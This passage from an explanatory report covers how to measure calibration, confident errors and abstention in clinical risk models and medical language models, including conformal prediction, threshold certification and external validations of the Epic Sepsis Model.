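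Comparing Brier scores between hospitals is risky because the score depends on the patients' risks as well as the model's errors. A fair comparison needs the same patients. By Hoessly's formulas, a model that predicts every patient's risk correctly has an expected score of 0.09 when each patient has a 10% risk and 0.16 when each has a 20% risk. Predicting 20% for patients whose risk is 10% adds only 0.01, so the difference in patients changes the score seven times as much as a ten-percentage-point error does.

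### What averages hide

Errors in the predicted risk of a rare condition have little effect on expected calibration error (ECE) or the Brier score. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and a model gives everyone a 2% risk. The prediction is twice the actual rate, yet the model's ECE is 0.01 and its Brier score is 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for a model that gives everyone the correct 1%.

Errors in different subgroups can cancel out, just as errors in different bins can. If a score gives 500 women and 500 men a 20% risk, and 30% of the women and 10% of the men have the event, the calibration plot for all 1,000 patients is perfect. Only separate plots show that the score is too low for women and too high for men. Van Calster and colleagues plotted ADNEX's calibration separately for premenopausal and postmenopausal women, and the researchers in the malnutrition study checked their model's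 calibration by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance.

Poor calibration may be limited to one kind of case. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on cases that varied in the severity of Alzheimer-type symptoms and in how clear the other information was. The model was somewhat underconfident overall, with mean confidence of 75% to 85% in conditions where it was usually right every time. But in moderate cases with conflicting signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Over nine trials, a model that really was right 73% of the time would do this badly about 7% of the time, and this was the worst of several conditions. The result is a reason to test such cases more thoroughly, but it does not establish that the model is overconfident in them.

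### How many cases, and at which probabilities

Small samples give unreliable calibration curves. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a score for deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, each with 100 patients, assuming the score was perfectly calibrated. The observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30% where the predicted risk was below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% where it was 90%. A hospital with only one of those samples could easily have rejected a well-calibrated score.

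A common rule of thumb is to include at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it. For a condition that affects 1% of patients, that means about 20,000 patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even this many events can leave calibration estimates imprecise, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks vary. Riley and colleagues calculate the required sample size separately for each model. For the covid-19 score, they calculated 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate. Estimating the AUROC to their chosen precision required only 347, so a study large enough to show good discrimination can still be too small to test calibration.

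With 949 patients, the simulated calibration curves still differed by 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. With 2,137 patients, the spread was 5 to 10 points, and Riley and colleagues doubted that this improvement was worth recruiting the extra patients. They would accept less precision elsewhere if the curve is precise around the probabilities at which doctors change their decisions.

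*Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* shows why it matters where on the risk scale an error occurs. The model estimates the risk of cancer in people with iron deficiency anaemia. It was well calibrated up to a risk of about 17%, but when it predicted a risk of 30%, the observed risk was only about 20%. About 92% of patients had predicted risks below 17.5%, and the rest belonged in the very high-risk group by either predicted or observed risk, so the error would not have changed how doctors classified them. It could still mislead a patient who asked for their exact risk.

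For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave risk thresholds for surgical decisions that ranged from 5% to 40%. So a five-point error could change which operation a woman has if her stated risk is 8%, but not if it is 80%.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

All these measures need a probability for each answer, and a language model offers at least three candidates.

The simplest way for a model to express confidence is to state a percentage. Any chatbot can give one, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer and need not match how often the model is right.

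Token probabilities come from the model's internal calculations. A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before it writes the letter of a multiple-choice answer, it computes a score ℓ, called a logit, for each option. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) ÷ Σ exp(ℓ_j)

For multiple-choice questions, the probability a model assigns to its chosen letter works well as a measure of its confidence. In free text, the same diagnosis can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording is not the probability that the diagnosis is right. Some companies also do not give users access to these probabilities.

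Anyone who can ask a model the same question repeatedly can measure how often its answers agree. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, asked a model the same radiology question several times with some randomness switched on. Their confidence figure is 100% if the model chooses the same option every time, and it falls as its choices vary more. They point out that this figure measures stability and is not a calibrated probability. A model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. Across 34 models answering without reference material, average agreement was 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient.

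A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ widely. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and replaced the correct option in each with "insufficient information". Mistral-7B, a small open model, stated an average confidence of 99.8%, while its token probabilities averaged 65.7%. It chose "insufficient information", the right response, only 23.8% of the time. For GPT-4o the two figures were close, at 86.3% and 88.3%, but it was right only 38.2% of the time. Both measures can therefore be wrong even when they agree, and only comparing them with outcomes can show this.

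*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes from recent studies that neither stated nor token-based confidence carries much information about whether a medical answer is right. It attributes this to later training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, because this training raises accuracy while inflating confidence. The conclusion is too sweeping for some models and tasks, since token probabilities ranked answers fairly well in tests by Steyvers and colleagues. Inflated confidence is also easy to correct after training, unlike poor ranking.

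### Counting confident errors

ECE treats a gap of 15 points the same way whether the system is too sure or not sure enough. In a clinic, a wrong answer stated with great confidence is usually worse than a right answer stated with too little. Tahermazandarani and colleagues therefore use the Unsafe Confident Error Rate (UCER), the share of all cases in which the answer is wrong and the confidence is at or above a threshold τ:

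UCER = (number of wrong answers with confidence ≥ τ) ÷ N

They set τ at 0.8. In the example of 100 answers, the 12 wrong answers at 95% give a UCER of 12%.

UCER can differ widely between systems of similar accuracy. On the original 500 questions, GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time and GPT-4o 78.4%, but their UCERs were 3.4% and 18.0%. Both models are now out of date, and part of the gap may come from the choice of threshold, since GPT-5's average stated confidence was 81%, very close to the threshold. If the example system stated 79% confidence instead of 95%, its UCER would fall from 12% to 0, even though the same 12 answers would be wrong. That improvement is partly real, because the lower confidence would give users more warning. Still, a study should report UCER at several thresholds, together with the share of right answers above each one, because a system that is never confident would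 otherwise get a perfect score.

Studies also count different things. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), which tested models on brain scans, uses the same 0.8 threshold but divides by the number of answered questions, which excludes abstentions. Wind and colleagues call an answer "dangerously overconfident" only if it is wrong, has at least 80% agreement, and is an option that a radiologist had marked as potentially harmful. Without reference material, the 34 models they tested were wrong on 26.5% of questions on average, and 8.0% of all answers were dangerously overconfident.

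The rate of dangerous overconfidence did not always fall as accuracy rose. When the models received passages from the radiology website Radiopaedia, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 76.0% and dangerous overconfidence fell to 5.7%. With a multi-step search, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but dangerous overconfidence returned to 8.0%.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts the stated probabilities without retraining the model. It needs a set of cases with known outcomes and a separate set to test the result.

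Platt scaling fits the regression used for the calibration slope and takes its output as the new probability. For the 100 answers, the fitted formula is logit(new p) = 0.25 + 0.39 × logit(p), which turns 95% into 80% and leaves 60% unchanged. A simpler version corrects only the intercept, which lowers 95% to 91% and 60% to 44%. Average confidence then matches the 72% accuracy, but ECE rises from 0.09 to 0.13 because the 60% figure was already correct.

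Temperature scaling, which is common for image classifiers and language models, divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which lowers the confidence of an overconfident model. Isotonic regression uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to group neighboring stated probabilities, and replaces each one with the observed frequency in its group. It assumes only that higher stated probabilities go with higher frequencies, but it can fit random variation when there are few cases.

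Van Calster and colleagues applied the two-number regression to ADNEX. ECE fell from 0.091 to 0.017 and the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, though these figures overstate the improvement because the correction was fitted and tested on the same 894 women. The AUROC stayed at 0.911. The old probabilities had been too low, so the correction put more women above the 10% threshold. At that threshold, the score missed 7 cancers instead of 20 but flagged 269 benign tumours instead of 164, and accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. A surgeon who chooses a 10% threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated, and 105 more false alarms for 13 more cancers is just inside that limit. Accuracy is lower for the better-calibrated score because it counts a false alarm as being as bad as a missed cancer.

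The AUROC did not change because the correction is monotone, meaning that a higher old probability always becomes a higher new one, so patients keep their order. The same applies to error ranking if the rescaling acts on the confidence figure itself. In the example, error ranking is 0.62 whether the system's confidence figures are 95% and 60% or 80% and 60%, because their order is the same. Isotonic regression can change it slightly because cases merged into one group get the same value and become ties.

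With two possible outcomes, a classifier's confidence in its answer is the larger of p and 1 − p. Temperature scaling moves both probabilities towards 50% or both away from it, so the answers and their order by confidence stay the same. Adding an intercept can change a few answers and their order. For example, multiplying the odds by 2.25, as for ADNEX, turns one woman's 40% risk of malignancy into 60% and another's 60% risk into 77%. Before the correction, the classifier answers "benign" for the first woman and "malignant" for the second, with 60% confidence in each answer. Afterwards it answers "malignant" for both, with 60% and 77% confidence. Such reversals occur only near 50%, so error ranking usually changes little.

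When questions have three or more options, even temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. For example, a model might give the options probabilities of 55%, 45% and almost 0% on one question, and 60%, 20% and 20% on another. At T = 2, the leading option falls to about 52% on the first question and 46% on the second, so the first answer becomes the more confident one. The new ranking does not necessarily make errors easier to find.

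*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that two open language models were strongly overconfident on medical examination questions. Rescaling their confidence with a single temperature removed most of the calibration error, but withholding the least confident answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model. Rescaling does not change how confidence ranks the answers, so a hospital that wants to catch more errors needs a confidence signal that ranks them better.

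## How should abstention be measured?

A hospital that withholds a system's least confident answers needs to know how many answers it gives up and how many errors remain. If a system receives N cases, answers n of them and gets e of those wrong, then

coverage = n ÷ N

selective risk = e ÷ n

Selective risk (the error rate among answered cases) and coverage (the share of cases answered) can each look good on their own. A system can lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest cases, or reach full coverage by guessing. A system that answers nothing makes no errors, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that its selective risk is undefined, because there are no answered cases to divide by.

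### The risk–coverage curve

Moving the confidence threshold changes both coverage and selective risk, and a risk–coverage curve shows how. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) plots one for software that classifies cervical smears. The method ranks the test images by confidence, then computes the error rate for the most confident image, for the top two, and so on until it has included them all. The horizontal axis shows coverage, the share of images included, and the vertical axis shows selective risk, the error rate among those images. If confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, the curve stays near zero for most of its length, then rises to the system's overall error rate at full coverage. If confidence carries no information, the curve is flat apart from chance variation.

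System B, the invented system that abstains on 150 of 1,000 cases, has two known points on its curve. In normal use, its coverage is 85% and its selective risk is 4%. If it has to answer every case, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 12%. System A has the same confidence in every case, so its curve is a flat line at 8%.

The two curves cross. If B started answering its withheld cases in random order, its selective risk would reach 8% at about 92% coverage. B's answers will therefore have a lower error rate than A's in a hospital that can pass at least 8% of cases to a clinician, but a higher one in a hospital that needs an answer for every patient.

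A language model trained to abstain may have no threshold to adjust, in which case it gives a single point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) handles this by comparing systems at matched coverage. If the trained model answers 85% of questions, the researchers set the other system's threshold so that it also answers 85%, and compare the error rates.

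### The area under the curve

Researchers who compare many methods often reduce each curve to one number, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for N cases ranked by confidence:

AURC = (1 ÷ N) × Σ R_i

R_i is the error rate among the i most confident answers, and the sum runs from i = 1 to N. A lower AURC is better. System A's AURC is 0.080. System B's is about 0.046, assuming the order is random within its answered cases and within its withheld cases.

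Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. In a set of ten answers with one error, moving the error from first to second place in the confidence ranking lowers AURC from 0.293 to 0.193. This drop is nine times as large as the one from moving the error from ninth place to tenth, which lowers AURC from 0.021 to 0.010.

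AURC can therefore favour a system that is worse in both accuracy and error ranking. Traub and colleagues found such a case in a test on everyday photographs, where a few very confident errors decided the comparison. Many of those photographs were ambiguous or had the wrong label.

Their alternative, AUGRC, replaces selective risk with e ÷ N, the share of all cases that end in a wrong answer that the system did not withhold. The area under this new curve depends only on accuracy and error ranking:

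AUGRC = (1 − error ranking) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

This gives 0.040 for System A and 0.026 for System B, meaning that 4.0% of A's cases and 2.6% of B's would end in a wrong answer that reaches the user, averaged over all possible thresholds. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence measures on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets.

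AURC gives confident errors extra weight, which is reasonable because nobody will check them. But it sets the weight by an error's place in the confidence ranking, not by the harm the error could do. A few wrong labels can therefore decide the result, and medical labels are often just the majority opinion of a panel. Researchers who want to measure confident errors can count them directly, for example with the Unsafe Confident Error Rate.

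Both areas also average over thresholds that no hospital would use, such as one that leaves 95% of cases unanswered. Comparing AURC values between papers is also risky. The researchers in the cervical smear study trained five versions of the software, each with its own confidence correction, and warn that pooling all five sets of predictions can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the five separate values. For a hospital choosing between systems, the selective risk at the coverage it can staff is more useful than either area.

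### Why an abstention rate means little on its own

The abstention rate (1 minus coverage) does not show whether a system abstained in the right cases. Whether abstaining was right also depends on whether a correct and safe answer was available.

| | System answers | System withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A correct, safe answer is available | Useful answer, or an ordinary error | Over-abstention |
| No correct or safe answer is available | False action | Justified abstention |

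A chatbot commits a false action if it recommends a dose when the safe dose depends on the patient's kidney function and that information is missing. It over-abstains if it declines to recommend a dose even though the question contains everything it needs.

Three hypothetical systems show how little we can learn from the abstention rate. Each receives 1,000 questions, 200 of which have no safe answer, and each abstains on 200 questions.

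| What the system withholds | Abstention rate | False actions, among the 200 | Over-abstentions, among the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the 200 without a safe answer | 20% | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| 200 questions at random | 20% | 160 (80%) | 160 (20%) |
| 200 questions that have a safe answer | 20% | 200 (100%) | 200 (25%) |

The term "abstention rate" is ambiguous. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains, which is 1 minus the false action rate. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of all questions on which the model abstains. The random system in the table has an abstention rate of 20% by both definitions, but the first system has a rate of 100% by the first definition and 20% by the second.

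How useful a system's abstentions are in a clinic depends on how many questions there lack a safe answer, as well as on the two error rates. Suppose a system has a false action rate of 10% and an over-abstention rate of 10%. On a benchmark where half of 1,000 questions have no safe answer, it abstains on 500 questions, and 90% of those abstentions are justified. In a clinic where only 50 of 1,000 questions lack a safe answer, it abstains on 45 of those and 95 of the others, so only 32% of its abstentions are justified. Clinicians who see mostly needless referrals may stop taking them seriously. The two rates may also change with the type of question. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset but almost none in a medical one.

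Researchers also have to decide which questions have an available answer. Machcha and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini delete the details needed to answer medical questions, which makes a large test easy to build but may leave some questions answerable. For an image classifier, researchers can instead record what the system would have answered and count an answer as available if it would have been right. By this definition, System B withholds 64 of its 880 right answers, an over-abstention rate of 7%, and gives 34 of its 120 wrong ones, a false action rate of 28%. This definition counts every wrong answer the system gives as a false action, even on a question that a better system could have answered. Researchers need to state which definition they use.

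Abstention is also harder to measure in language models because they can abstain and answer in the same reply, for example by writing that a scan is inconclusive but probably shows a benign cyst. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) recorded the two separately in an experiment that pushed models towards abstaining by altering their internal activity. Qwen 3.5 abstained in 88% of all replies, made up of 60% that also attempted an answer and 28% that did not. In four other models, most abstentions came without an answer. A clinician who reads "probably benign" has received an answer, so a safety study should count that reply as an answer and check whether it was right.

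### What diagnostic-test research does with inconclusive results

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, divide unclear diagnostic test results into two kinds. An invalid result comes from a failed test, such as one on a contaminated urine sample, and repeating the test may help. A valid inconclusive result comes from a test that worked but gave a value between clearly normal and clearly abnormal, and a repeat will probably give a similar value. Abstentions by clinical AI divide in the same way. A new photograph can help if the first was blurred, but not if it was sharp and the classifier estimated a 50% probability of disease.

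The STARD checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests includes an item on how researchers handled indeterminate results. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, which explains this item, notes that as much as 40% of a test's results can be indeterminate and that ignoring them can bias the accuracy estimates. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% of the studies reported indeterminate results adequately.

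A study of ovarian masses shows how much the handling of unclear results can matter. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 300 women who later had surgery, of whom 155 had a malignant mass. The Simple Rules, a short checklist of ultrasound features, gave no result for 74 women, 51 of whom had cancer. ChatGPT with GPT-5, a model from 2025, received a written description of each mass and gave no clear answer for 27 women, 14 of whom had cancer. Soccio and colleagues calculated sensitivity, the share of cancers that a method flags, both excluding these women and counting each of them as an error. The last row of the table adds a third option, in which the hospital treats every unclear result as a suspected cancer.

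| Handling of women without a clear result | Sensitivity of the Simple Rules | Sensitivity of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the analysis | 83 of 104 (80%) | 112 of 141 (79%) |
| Counted as errors | 83 of 155 (54%) | 112 of 155 (72%) |
| Treated as suspected cancer | 134 of 155 (86%) | 126 of 155 (81%) |

The two methods look equally sensitive when the analysis drops unclear results, but this leaves out a third of the cancers for the Simple Rules and only a tenth for ChatGPT. When the analysis includes every patient, and therefore all 155 cancers, ChatGPT detects more cancers by itself, but the Simple Rules detect more if a specialist reliably examines every woman they cannot classify.

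Treating unclear results as suspected cancer, as in the last row, lowers specificity (the share of benign masses left unflagged) from 96% to 81%, because the Simple Rules also gave no result for 23 women with benign masses.

Dropping inconclusive results can inflate positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, while barely changing sensitivity. Shinkins and colleagues give an example of 747 patients who had a CT scan for suspected bladder cancer, 111 of whom had an inconclusive result. Without those 111, sensitivity was 94% and positive predictive value was 99%. Patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a bladder examination, so the researchers counted them as positive. Sensitivity was then 95%, but positive predictive value fell to 58%. Their general advice is to analyse a test the way doctors will use it.

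Statisticians disagree about whether to count every unclear result as an error. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* counted unreadable CT scans of the heart arteries as errors and found lower sensitivity and specificity than earlier reviews, most of which had excluded those scans or counted them as positive. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* re-analysed 26 studies of these scans with a model that treats unreadable scans as missing data. Its estimates were close to those obtained by excluding the unreadable scans.

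Part of this disagreement is about which quantity to estimate. The missing-data model is closer to measuring how well the scan works when a doctor can read it. A hospital also needs to know how many patients will leave without a result, so it needs the number of unclear results among patients with and without the disease. Readers can calculate any of the versions from those counts. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes a six-cell table for these counts, with rows for positive, inconclusive and negative results, and a nine-cell version for studies in which the reference test can also be inconclusive.

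### Conformal prediction

These measures describe how a system performed in a past test, but a hospital that sets a threshold would also like some assurance about future patients. Conformal prediction (the conformal inference described earlier) offers some. Machcha and colleagues apply it to medical multiple-choice questions, using 30% of the questions to set the cut-off and aiming for 90% of the answer sets to contain the correct answer.

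1. **Score.** For each case, take the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and subtract it from 1. If the model gave the correct diagnosis 80%, the score is 0.20, and if it gave it only 10%, the score is 0.90.
2. **Calibration set.** Do this for 99 cases with known answers that played no part in training the model, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. **Quantile.** For a 90% target, take the score in place (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
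4. **Prediction set.** For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score of their correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th of the original scores, and when it is, the set includes the correct diagnosis. The probabilities do not have to be calibrated for this to hold, but poor ones make the sets larger.

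If the model gives a patient 70% for pneumonia, 20% for a blood clot in the lung and 10% for heart failure, the set contains pneumonia and the clot. If it gives another patient 92% for pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia. A developer can turn this into an abstention rule by having the system answer only when the set contains a single diagnosis.

However, the 90% guarantee does not apply to those single answers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get one diagnosis and 400 get several. The method allows about 100 sets to miss the correct diagnosis. Larger sets are less likely to miss it, so in the worst case all 100 misses are among the 600 single answers, and 17% of the answers that clinicians receive are wrong. (Papers on conformal prediction call the 90% "coverage", which has nothing to do with the share of cases a system answers.)

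### Certifying the answers a system gives

A hospital that wants to limit errors among the answers it receives has to test those answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) describe a procedure for choosing the uncertainty threshold above which a model abstains. They run the model on calibration questions with known answers and record whether each response was right and its uncertainty score. For each candidate threshold, they count the accepted answers and the errors among them, then compute an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with those counts. They choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound below the chosen limit. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure reports that the limit is unattainable.

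The bound is easiest to calculate when none of the n accepted answers is wrong. If the true error rate were r, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − r)^n. The Clopper–Pearson method sets the bound at the r for which this chance equals δ, the accepted risk of certifying a system that is not good enough:

upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n)

To certify with 95% confidence that a system's error rate on accepted cases is at most 2%, a hospital needs 149 accepted cases without an error. A system with a 2% error rate has a 0.98^n chance of making no errors in n cases, and this chance first falls below 5% at 149 cases, going from 5.03% at 148 to 4.93%. With one error the hospital needs 236 accepted cases, and with two it needs 313. Withheld cases do not count, so a system with 85% coverage needs about 175 labelled cases to produce 149 accepted ones.

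These are minimum numbers, and a good system can easily fail a test that uses them. If the true error rate is 1%, half the permitted rate, the system has only a 22% chance of giving 149 answers without an error. To give such a system an 80% chance of passing, the hospital needs about 1,000 accepted cases and must allow a few errors among them.

The choice of bound can determine whether any threshold is certified. Dong and Shinnou also try a simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which would require 3,745 error-free cases instead of the 149 required by Clopper–Pearson. They tested the model OpenChat-3.5 on general-knowledge questions with a 5% error limit. Clopper–Pearson certified a threshold in all 100 random splits of the data, while the simpler bound never did. With the certified thresholds, the model answered 67% of questions on average, and 3.9% of its answers were wrong,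 compared with 11.8% when it answered every question.

The hospital needs more cases if it chooses the threshold on the same data, because each threshold it tries is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. The standard correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With ten candidates, a threshold needs 263 accepted cases without an error, and with 100 it needs 377. Alternatively, the hospital can choose the threshold on one group of patients and certify it on another, where 149 accepted cases without an error are enough.

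Dong and Shinnou's proof includes this correction, but their experiments leave it out. They justify the omission with a method that tests thresholds in a fixed order, which is valid if testing stops at the first failure. Their published algorithm tests every observed score without stopping, so the proof does not cover it. The effect may be visible in one of their harder tests, on commonsense questions with a 5% limit on the error rate. For the model Vicuna-13B, a threshold passed in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%.

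Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, applied the correction to medical images. They tested five open models on three collections of questions about X-rays, other scans and pathology slides, with 100 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence. Most of their results use an error limit of 20%, which they describe as illustrative rather than clinically acceptable.

When the researchers chose a threshold that gave at most 20% errors on the calibration questions, without certifying it, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With certified thresholds, it exceeded 20% in only one of 210 cases, where it was 20.3%. But often no threshold could be certified. At a 5% limit, none passed in any of 462 tests, with or without further training of the confidence measure.

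The study also examined how a hospital should use its labelled cases. The hospital can use them all to certify a threshold, or use half to train a better confidence measure on local data and the rest to certify. With 1,000 labelled questions from one collection, and one certificate for all five models, the second option raised the share of answers accepted under the 20% limit from 6.8% to 37.6%. With fewer labels, it can lower that share. For one model with 500 labelled questions, the share was 48.7% with the existing measure but only 5.1% with a newly trained one, because training left too few questions for certification.

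Neither error ranking nor calibration predicted which confidence measures would do well. On one collection, two measures scored almost the same on error ranking (0.627 and 0.625), but the hospital could have accepted 2.1% of answers with one and 7.1% with the other. Certification depends on how many errors there are among the most confident answers, which an average over all answers can hide.

All these calculations require independent cases. Five models answered each question in the study, and a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated the five answers as independent, one confidence measure appeared to certify 26.9% of answers. The figure fell to 6.0% when they treated each question as one case, and when they treated each image as one case, no existing measure certified any answers in that collection. Similarly, a hospital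 that tests software on 149 scans from 50 patients has fewer than 149 independent cases.

Conformal prediction and risk control also assume exchangeability, which in practice means that future patients must resemble those in the calibration set. Suppose a system's accepted answers are wrong for 1% of typical patients and 10% of unusual ones. If a tenth of the patients are unusual, the error rate is 1.9% and the system meets a 2% limit. If a new referral agreement raises their share to 30%, the error rate becomes 3.7%, although neither the software nor the threshold has changed.

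A hospital may know the outcome only for patients who had a biopsy, and such selective labels can make the calibration set differ from future patients from the start. Khanmohammadi and colleagues advise labelling new cases and certifying again after the scanner or the mix of patients changes. A hospital that learns the outcome of one accepted case a day needs about five months to collect 149 labelled cases.

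## How well calibrated are the risk models and classifiers used in hospitals?

Many American hospitals use risk scores that come with their electronic records software. Epic Systems, which has about 41% of the inpatient market for that software, released a sepsis score called the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers have measured the model's discrimination many times. They have published far less about its calibration, and the results they have published show poor calibration.

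### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. AUROCs at single sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

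Some of that modest performance came from doctors' own judgment, because the first version used antibiotics as an input and its score could rise when a doctor already suspected an infection. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a study in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

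Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had all retrained it this way. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff score that would flag 60% of sepsis cases in advance at each one.

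| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

On the same patients, the first version's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second version's was higher at every site. But staff would still have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

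The differences between sites are large, given that each site had tuned the model. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising infections that patients arrive with than those they acquire in hospital. Most sepsis began in the emergency department at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, whereas most began later at Michigan and Oregon.

Epic also advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores from the first hour of a stay if no blood count is available, which amounts to an abstention rule. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the figure was 30%, a threshold that flags 60% of the remaining cases flags only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

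The AUROC also depends on whether researchers evaluate patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. They first used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. They then checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse receiving alerts experiences. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later, correct ones.

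### What a sepsis score means as a probability

Scores run from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. They trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, and ran it on 198,494 later encounters without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.05 with the scores read as percentages.

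An ECE of 0.05 is large when only 2.9% of these encounters involved sepsis. A model that gave every patient a risk of 0% would have an ECE of 0.029, and underestimating every patient's risk could not produce a higher one. At least some of the scores must therefore be too high, probably including those at the top of the scale, because no more than half of the flagged patients developed sepsis however high Dutta and colleagues set the threshold. They call the calibration "relatively poor".

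Wong and colleagues put calibration plots in a supplement and give no calibration figure in the article, but their other results allow a rough check. If a score of 37 meant a 37% risk, and higher scores meant higher risks, at least 37% of the patients who reached 37 should develop sepsis. At Emory, 25% did. The share was below the score at all four sites, though only slightly at Michigan. In the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, 14.5% of patients who reached 25 developed sepsis. Part of the gap comes from rescoring patients every 15 minutes, because one unusually high score is enough to flag a patient.

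A hospital can work around this by treating the score as a ranking and choosing its own cut-off, as Epic expects. That does not help a doctor who sees a 60 on the screen and reads it as a probability. A cut-off from one hospital is also of little use in another. A cut-off of 37 flags 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan needs a lower cut-off, 14, to flag the same share.

### How often researchers check calibration

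Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside studies of seven Epic models, which predict events such as deterioration, readmission and death. They wanted to look beyond the AUROC but could not pool calibration results because most of the studies did not report any. Yapıcı found the same gap in research on joint replacement.

Outside studies of Epic's End-of-Life Care Index had a pooled AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.89 in Epic's own tests. For the Deterioration Index, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.80. A hospital therefore cannot know without checking whether a supplier's figures will hold locally. If a model ranks patients less well in a new hospital than it did in development, its probabilities are probably also too extreme there, unless somebody has corrected them.

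### Why the probabilities go wrong

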